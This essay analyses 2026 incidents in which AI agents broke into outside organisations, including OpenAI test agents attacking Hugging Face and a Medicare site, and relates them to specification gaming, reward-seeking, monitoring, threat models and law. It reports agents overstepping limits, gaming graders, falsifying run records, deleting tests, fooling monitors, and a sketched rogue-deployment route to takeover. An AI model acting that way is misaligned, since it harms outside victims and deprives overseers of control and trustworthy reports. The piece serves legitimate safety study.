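The espionage case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group's operators began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and the operators returned at a few points to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operators worked for two to ten minutes.

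Claude made many decisions inside the victims' networks, such as which stolen data was valuable, and Anthropic describes some of this work as "self-directed targeting". But the operators had already chosen which organisations to attack. An AI can evidently do nearly all the work of an attack without choosing the victim, so its share of the work is a poor guide to who chose the victim.

Less skilled attackers leave more decisions to the agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server the attacker had broken into. The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this". The agents looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected data and estimated what it would sell for. The attacker still seems to have supplied the targets, since "this" must refer to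 something.

In another campaign, attackers came closer to letting machines choose the victims. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) examined control panels that attackers had left open on the internet. Cairn is a system that coordinates AI agents to pursue a given objective against a given target. One cluster of panels contained more than 1,100 attack projects, many apparently generated by software. A typical task involved shopping websites in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States that had traffic within a set range and where a program had checked that customers could place orders.

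Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, relays a Reuters investigation that attributes the campaign to a single hacker. The hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of over 100 companies, at about $50 per company. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the total cost at about $5,000.

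At these prices, the hacker had little reason to look at each shop and may never have heard of most of them, but wanted to get into any that met the criteria. A shopkeeper who read the task would recognise their business as one of the hacker's intended victims. Nobody at Services Australia could have recognised the agency as an intended victim by reading a question about skin medicines.

A criminal could tell an agent only to "make money", hoping that it will rob someone. The instruction is harmless if taken literally, and the agent picks the victim, but this is still misuse because the user wants a robbery. An investigator could not learn the user's intent from the instruction alone and would need other evidence about the user.

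Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, suggest that whoever delegates a task to an autonomous system stays responsible for what it foreseeably does. This is sensible, but it would not separate misuse from cases where the agent selects its own target. After the events of 2026, anyone who gives an agent a hard question can foresee some risk of a break-in, but accepting a small risk is different from wanting the harm.

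Sometimes the person directing the agent is neither its operator nor its usual user. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. One researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret and later to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and went ahead after the researcher approved twice. The reset destroyed Ash's email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall, but the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

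The researcher asked for the deletion and approved the reset, while the agent came up with the destructive method. A malicious stranger could have done the same on purpose, which would be misuse by a non-owner. Either way, the owner was not a self-selected target, because the owner ran the agent and so was not a third party. The agents in the study also carried out most other requests from non-owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

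In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, nobody wanted the harm and no human picked the victim. One sign of this is that OpenAI had to find out whom its agents had attacked. The four other services were not known at first, as Mehammer reported in *OpenAI-agent angrep flere enn først kjent* (2026). The espionage group already knew its targets because it had entered them itself.

### The objection that humans made the real choice

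Melanie Mitchell's remark that an AI system asked to hack will hack is the best short argument against treating these cases separately from misuse. On this view, people made the decisions that mattered. According to Scientific American, developers had built agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, then placed them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments.

OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion strengthen this objection. The company trained a model to be persistent, left out its product safeguards, set tasks that were probably impossible and resumed testing after agents had already misbehaved. A different decision at any of these points might have prevented the attack. On this view, it is wrong to say that the agents chose Hugging Face, and saying so excuses OpenAI's negligence.

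Mitchell also considers people who deliberately equip agents to cause harm the more immediate danger. The numbers support this. A single hacker got into more than 100 companies' websites, far more organisations than the known cases of self-selection involve. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of the accounts it banned.

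Marius Hobbhahn sees the spread of unauthorised behaviour across several developers as a sign that it is hard to eliminate and not one company's mistake. "The labs have multibillion-dollar incentives to not make the models like this," Hobbhahn told Scientific American, "and they still can't do it." OpenAI's researchers gave an example at a security conference in August. After the company rebuilt its internal package service and deleted the agents' message board, the agents re-created the board by another method.

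Several of the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI came from the same contractor's test environment, which weakens the evidence from the similarity between developers. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to train models to be persistent, which may work against their incentive to prevent break-ins. Hobbhahn may still be right that the behaviour is hard to remove, but we cannot tell from the security tests alone whether the incidents reflect a stubborn tendency in the models or a shared fault in how people tested them.

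The data-retrieval cases are a better answer to Mitchell, because nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. But humans had created risky conditions there too, for instance by letting a model without full safeguards use the live internet. So the broader objection that human decisions lie behind every incident still stands.

This version is correct, and it shows that people can be at fault for the conditions they set up, but not that they chose the victims. OpenAI's decisions made it more likely that someone would become a victim without determining who. If the agent had got into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which it apparently tried first, and found the figure there, it would have had no reason to attack the Medicare website, even with every human decision the same.

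Unlike a flood, which reaches a house whatever is inside, the agent went to the Medicare website because of what it might find there. Ciaran Martin told Scientific American that humans create agents and give them their tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that". One can agree with Martin and still hold that the agent picked the victim, because an operator who runs agents without monitoring them may be seriously at fault, perhaps legally, without having picked anyone.

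### Where defences against misuse fall short

Defences against misuse often start by finding a person with bad intentions. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, it banned the group's accounts, notified the authorities and improved the classifiers that look for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from influence campaigns to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each, people were trying to use Claude for malicious purposes. The Medicare case involved no such person. OpenAI was running the agent itself and had asked it about spending on skin medicines.

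Checking requests is difficult even when the user is a criminal. In the sessions that OALABS recovered, Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised security tests or research, and Help Net Security notes that thousands of legitimate professionals describe their work the same way. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which exposed the purpose of the work. When an agent selects its own target, the user's purpose is harmless, so even a perfect check of that purpose would find nothing wrong.

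Happe and colleagues point out that asking a human to approve risky steps lets well-meaning operators prevent harm they do not want, but that a malicious operator can approve the attack. The espionage group's operators did this. By contrast, an employee who wanted an old flood survey would presumably refuse if an agent asked to break into the county archive.

An agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval is less useful, and people who rely heavily on AI may approve its suggestions without thinking. The request also has to reach the right person. Ash asked before resetting its email, but it asked the stranger instead of its owner.

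Some defences against misuse, such as OpenAI's product safeguards, still help when they examine the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. But a command that is legitimate in an authorised security test can be an intrusion on someone else's server, so a classifier also needs information about who owns the system and what the owner has allowed. Banning the user afterwards would do little good, because the user had asked a harmless question and the same model would keep working for everyone else.

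## How this differs from specification gaming

The Medicare break-in may remind engineers of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a machine-learning system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. If an agent that attacks an outsider is doing the same thing, engineers already have a decade of research on the problem.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the standard definition of the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without producing the result its designers wanted. The specification is whatever determines what counts as success, usually a score. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting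 targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a newer definition, which counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. Both definitions cover the boat. They can differ on an agent that delivers exactly what the user wanted by an improper route, because the user intended the outcome but not the action.

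### Why it looks like gaming

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as reward hacking. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym without carrying out the attacks it was meant to measure, and they were trying to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs. In every case they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not a human.

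When OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in training, it found agents that had earned reward by cheating. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It got hold of the hidden copy and submitted that instead. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

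According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the intrusion. In one of those runs, agents also began to probe systems outside the task more often, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. These increases do not prove that reward caused them, but other research supports that explanation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with deliberate loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit them without being told to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

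The likely mechanism is familiar. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that a scorer checking only whether an agent completed its task rewards any method that completes it. On this account, the boat and the Medicare agent have the same problem, because in both cases the score left out something the designers cared about.

Krakovna and colleagues anticipated something like the break-ins of 2026. They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and assumptions that never occurred to the designer. In one of their examples, the designers of a hypothetical traffic management system wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security flaws, and a sufficiently clever agent might find and exploit one. They would count this as specification gaming, and the road authority could be an outside victim.

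### Where the two come apart

Anyone who concludes that an agent selecting its own targets is only a kind of specification gaming has to believe that the two have the same cause, that attacking an outsider is always a way of gaming a score, and that a better specification would prevent both.

The evidence for a common cause is good but incomplete. In both of OpenAI's training examples, agents got round restrictions in OpenAI's own environment, so no outsider was involved. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Training may therefore have taught agents to disregard boundaries in general, without teaching them anything specific about other people's boundaries. Even a shared cause would not make specification gaming and target selection the same problem, just as missing an exit and hitting a cyclist are different problems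 even when tiredness causes both.

The claim that attacking an outsider is always specification gaming is weaker. Specification gaming depends on what the designer of a score intended, while target selection depends on what the agent does to an outsider, so either can occur without the other. If Hugging Face had invited OpenAI's agents to test its defences, the agents would still have been trying to cheat on ExploitGym, but they would not have wronged the company. If OpenAI had not minded how its agents got the flags, looking for a shortcut would not have been cheating, but the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face.

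The designer also gets to decide whether an unexpected solution counts as gaming, but nobody running an agent has that authority over what is done to outsiders. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over, because its reward depended on the height of the block's underside. At the other is a celebrated move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and which its designers welcomed. No objective test separates the two kinds of solution, so the distinction depends on what the designer wanted. OpenAI likewise notes that it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, but it cannot consent to a break-in on behalf of a county archive.

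If gaming and target selection are separate, there should be cases of each without the other:

| | No outside victim | An outside victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaming** | The racing boat; a model that deletes the test it cannot pass | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| **No gaming** | A model that skips a task it cannot do | The stranger on the fitness-class waitlist |

The familiar kind of specification gaming does not harm outsiders. In *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server for storing code, then deleted the script meant to test the server. GPT-5 Mini could not build a database program, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that produced the expected outputs. A user who relied on either result would be misled, but no outsider was harmed.

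The Hugging Face incident belongs in the cell for gaming with a victim, although the gaming and the attack were separate acts. The agents already had flags that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so they could have gamed the test without attacking anyone.

For the cell with neither, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models several data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty file instead of a description. The models knew that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format, so an invented answer would pass. When the instructions said to skip any task they could not solve, Grok invented an answer 7% of the time and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. Similar permission worked less well on coding problems.

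The waitlist case is the most important for the argument. A man asked an assistant to move him up a list, and it did. The assistant had not misread the request or fooled a grader, and the only problem was that a stranger lost a place. Similarly, an agent that broke into the county archive and returned with the genuine flood survey would give the housing association exactly the document it wanted.

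A defender of the single category could fairly object that this depends on the definition. Nobody intended the assistant to remove the stranger, so under the newer definition its action was gaming if anything scored it highly. The same reasoning would move many data-retrieval break-ins into the gaming row, but not all of them. The agents that tried and failed to break into the Canadian archive earned nothing by trying, so even the newer definition does not count those attempts as gaming. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not get its code accepted either, and there is no sign that anyone was scoring it. Stretching the term further to include unsuccessful attempts and informal goals would make it mean roughly "unwanted behaviour in pursuit of a goal", and an engineer who heard it would not know whether to fix a test or contact a victim.

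### Would "harm no one" be enough?

Engineers usually deal with specification gaming by improving the specification, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) notes. If the specification failed because it left out other people, the obvious fix is to add them. An operator could put "harm no one" in every agent's instructions, and a developer could build the same rule into the reward.

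Better instructions would probably help a lot. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's public products reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the two together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

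Instructions that forbid specific behavior are limited by what they leave out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried telling models not to use the exact trick that each task made possible. Gaming fell for every model except one that already rarely did it. It almost disappeared in a task about recording sales, but fell much less on coding problems. They also point out that in real use nobody would know all the possible tricks in advance. Possible victims are just as hard to list, because someone asking about spending on skin medicines has no reason to mention the Medicare website.

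The rule "Harm no one" needs no list, but it leaves the agent to decide what counts as harm and who has agreed to what. Permission is often unclear. Some of the Australian data that agents retrieved may have been public by design, and an agent could mistake a key on an open web page for an invitation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and still apparently assumed that the company had agreed to take part. An agent could make these mistakes while sincerely trying to follow the rule.

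The rule is harder to build into the reward than to write down. A grader that only compares the agent's figure with the correct one cannot enforce the rule. It would have to check how the agent got the figure, who owned each system the agent used, and what those owners allowed. If it did this badly, training could teach agents to avoid the breaches it detects and continue with the rest.

Other agents understood the limit and went past it. ExploitGym's instructions already restricted them to one weakness in one program, and some wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face. In simulation, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after the researchers added a statement forbidding it. Clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem when an agent already understands the ones it has.

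*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps separate these failures. Let *G_H*(π) be how well a pattern of behaviour π is expected to meet the objective people stated, and *G_S*(π) how well it is expected to meet the criterion specified for the system. The criterion has a serious defect if maximising *G_S* can select behaviour that violates what people required. A difference between *G_H* and *G_S* is not enough to show this. If maximising *G_S* cannot select such behaviour, the fault may lie in what the system learned or in how it carried out the task.

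By this standard OpenAI's ExploitGym grader was defective, since it would have accepted a flag from an agent that cheated. But that defect does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents already had flags and so the attack added nothing to *G_S*. They attacked because they wrongly believed the grader checked how they got the flag and, probably, because earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. A grader that did check this would have caught the cheating, but it might not have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed the grader was checking.

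Someone who uses "specification" as broadly as Krakovna and colleagues do could answer that the earlier training was part of the specification too. That is true, but then "write a better specification" only means "train and instruct the agent so that it does not harm outsiders". Everyone wants that, and the proposal does not tell a developer how to do it.

### Side effects, wrong goals and useful strangers

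Three older ideas from AI safety also overlap with self-selected targets. One is negative side effects, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes as harms to parts of the world that an agent's objective ignores. In the paper's example, a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase. Breaking the vase does nothing to move the box, whereas a self-selected target is a means to the agent's goal. This difference affects the remedy the paper considers, which is to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. The penalty might save the vase, but it could miss an agent that quietly reads a file on someone else's server, because doing so changes very little.

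Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learns a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, although both goals led to the same behaviour in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers correctly rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for it. Goal misgeneralisation may have contributed to some of the security incidents, if practice exercises taught models that any system they can reach is part of the game. It is less helpful for explaining the Medicare case because, as far as anyone has reported, that agent was pursuing the figure it had been asked for.

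Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as getting resources and staying in operation. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed it. Of the three ideas, this one explains why outsiders become useful to an agent. They own most of the world's data, computers, money and passwords, and many tasks require some of these. For example, the Modal customer's application held no solution for the agent that took it over, but the agent then used the application's internet connection for many other purposes.

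A modest version of the theory is enough to explain most of the cases from 2026. The county archive is useful to an agent trying to get a flood survey and to almost no other agent, so ordinary reasoning about means and ends is enough to lead the agent there. We don't need to assume that it seeks power.

But usefulness does not explain why the agent goes ahead. A human researcher would also realise that the archive has the survey, and would not normally break in. Some evidence suggests that a model's willingness to act on such reasoning depends heavily on its instructions. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for behaviour that would help with almost any long-term objective, and found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects depending on the rest of the prompt.

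### Agents that aim at the grader

Reward-seeking is one possible reason for going ahead. Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeking model as one that has some representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. A model can reward hack without being a reward-seeker, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave well if it predicts that good behaviour will score highly.

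To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The second learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the style. The score was the first copy's rate minus the second's. A model that always follows the graders would use the style every time in the first copy and never in the second, for a score of 100 points. A model that always follows the leadership would score −100, and one that ignores both would score about zero.

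They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, the researchers also measured an open model that others had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

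The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description only in part. They were preoccupied with the grader, but some were willing to risk their own tasks for the other agents, which does not suggest a model concerned only with its own reward.

Højmark and colleagues measured programming style and honesty, not attacks on third parties. If their findings carry over, a reward-seeking agent would leave third parties alone when it expected a grader to care about them, but might not when it expected the grader to check only the answer. It could therefore pass a safety test about third parties and later break into a statistics site.

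Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a small project on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not overturn it.

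The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should make such arguments easier to test. If the simplified model is right, developers who train agents on a wider range of work to make them more useful may also be making them more attentive to graders, including graders that check only the answer.

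## What it changes in threat models

A threat model describes who might attack a system, why, what they would go after and how. Security teams use it to decide what to protect first. For example, a county archive might worry about extortion gangs and a resentful former employee. It would guard its payroll records closely because criminals could use them, and pay less attention to an old flood survey that no thief would want.

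That ranking assumes that an attacker's motive predicts the target. But an agent may need only the survey to finish its task, so the archive's exposure depends partly on what strangers ask their agents to find. Services Australia could hardly have guessed that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in. Scott Shambaugh had even less reason to expect the attack he faced for turning down a code change.

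Having little worth stealing also protects a target less than it used to. A burglar gives up when the effort exceeds the likely gain, but the agents at Hugging Face spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores.

Defenders can still partly predict which organisations an agent might target. Most of the known victims publish data, host software or datasets, or decide which code a project accepts, and many tasks depend on organisations like these. Such an organisation would benefit from asking which common tasks its systems could unblock, as well as who might wish it harm. The defences are mostly familiar. AISI recommends standard security practice and caution with outside code. In its exercise, a maintainer refused the agent's malicious change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

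AISI wrote that its incident, taken with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, "points to a shift in the risk landscape". Harm can now come from agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI wrote that "organizations should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction", but it warned mainly about hostile groups that will copy its agents' methods and aim them deliberately. OpenAI's warning changes how the hostile attacker in a threat model operates, while AISI's adds attacks that nobody wanted.

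Laboratories also have to revise their own threat models. Anthropic says that a practice network containing only fictional data may look low-risk because it holds nothing to steal, but a capable agent inside it is itself a substantial threat. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Outsiders can do little about this. Hugging Face, for example, had no way of knowing that OpenAI was starting a large security test on 7 July.

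Finally, copies of one model may all pick the same victim without communicating, because an organisation that is the obvious place to look for one copy is likely to be obvious to the others. All four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that attacked a real company attacked the same one. Anthropic reports that during the attack the model found user accounts that looked like leftovers from other capture-the-flag attempts, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them.

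### What the rates can and cannot tell us

Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If runs are independent and each has probability *p* of being affected, the chance of at least one affected run in *N* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the rate found in July, this is about 98.6% for 100,000 runs. A laboratory that runs this many tests should therefore expect behaviour this rare to occur.

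The result depends heavily on what we count. The four Opus 4.7 runs were repeats of one evaluation, so it may be fairer to count three incidents than six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review because they contained signs of internet access.

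| What we count | Rate | Chance of at least one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 98.6% |
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 88% |
| 7 runs in 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 1.3 million | 7% |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 0.15% |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because one run can produce several transcripts. Most of the 481 million transcripts also came from settings where the model may have had no route to an outsider, which makes the rate look reassuringly low. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell which other runs the first rate might apply to.

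AISI's exercise produced much higher rates. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included actions beyond the exercise. If the runs were independent and the models equally inclined to misbehave, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A fair comparison would also require that both models faced the same mix of practice networks and faulty instructions. The rates also don't measure severity, since a run in which an agent deceives a maintainer counts the same as one in which it registers a few accounts.

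These rates don't apply directly to ordinary use. The agents were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, which should make break-ins more likely than when an agent is booking a flight. But customers' agents work on the live internet all the time, and nobody reviews most of what they do.

The formula does not work when agents communicate with each other. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, we would expect about four affected runs in every 100,000. If agents attacked only in groups of 700, roughly the number that took part at Hugging Face, and the average rate stayed the same, the chance of any attack in 100,000 runs would fall from 98.6% to about 0.6%. But the victim of an attack would face 700 agents that share what they find. A laboratory could run many tests without incident and wrongly conclude that the risk was small.

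### What the usual safeguards would have changed

In a preliminary test after the intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from Codex, its coding product, could cut break-ins outside the task to under 1% of the rate with the generic instructions it gives research models. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered.

The remaining risk is harder to estimate because OpenAI gives the reduction without the baseline. If one run in ten originally went out of bounds, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, or about 100 in every 100,000 runs. If the baseline were Anthropic's 1 in 23,500, the same reduction would lower the chance of at least one affected run in 100,000 to about 4%, but over ten million runs, which a popular product can reach, the chance would be back at 98.6%.

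The test also used hacking tasks, where an instruction to stay within bounds has an obvious meaning. Such an instruction may help less when an agent is searching for a statistic and doesn't classify its next request as an attack. It also doesn't protect outsiders from the tests, since evaluators deliberately leave out some product safeguards. Those tests need containment that works even when the model misbehaves.

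Monitoring is another defence. OpenAI says that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Both companies were testing monitors on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than detecting new ones.

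An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Where safety frameworks and laws place the harm

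The large laboratories publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the laboratory will do when a model reaches them. In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion may have crossed the level at which OpenAI's framework required it to pause development. In August, OpenAI classified its model Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, though Astra stayed on track for a wide release, according to thezvi in *AI #181*.

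A capability level describes what a model could do if someone wanted it to. A very capable model that never attacks unasked would get the same classification as an equally capable one that often does. OpenAI's plan after the incident comes closer to addressing this problem, because it aims to define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as getting round a third party's security, and how they should respond.

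Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment as a threat in its own right. It argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from Anthropic's internal use of its models than from customers' use. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

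In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

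The risk of catastrophe can be low even if AI agents carry out several break-ins a year. Frameworks designed around mass casualties barely cover cases where an agent enters a security company's database or deceives a volunteer, and the main laws on advanced AI have a similar gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to naming the category. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. But it only includes risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing made public about the 2026 cases comes near either threshold.

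The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. An incident can qualify without casualties if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, which might qualify. However, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue it either way. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

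New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act with a broader reporting requirement. Developers would have had to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act closer to California's law but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's.

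The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, is better suited to smaller incidents. It lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, with no minimum number of victims. However, the AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on a public one, so the reporting obligation may cover only the part of the attack that used the public model.

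US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the incident with an AI Kill Switch Act, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A way to shut a model down is useful once someone knows what it is doing, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### From break-ins to catastrophe

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July intrusion, wrote afterwards that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was estimating how much of the distance to takeover the incident had covered, not the probability of one, and was measuring from the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers.

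Cotra describes a route to takeover that starts inside the AI company. Agents first establish a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. They then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its research and operations to agents, the group gains control over the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too. Writing in late August, Cotra thought that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover in that time.

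Some of the evidence fits the early steps. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period that Cotra and the other investigators examined, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argued that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment, but he doubted that one had occurred. The later steps depend on companies handing AI research over to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research.

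OpenAI sees the intrusion as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Anthropic says that in its own incidents, the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. On this view, most of what happened was due to poor test set-ups and could be prevented with better ones.

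This is a largely convincing account of July. With solvable tasks, the product's instructions and no way for agents to communicate, the attack would probably not have happened. But the same account is less reassuring as a forecast. OpenAI says that technical faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. One of Anthropic's practice targets shut down partway through an exercise, and faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not finish within the rules. Threat models should treat faulty set-ups as normal. In *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the think tank CNAS expects more such failures, with greater consequences as models improve.

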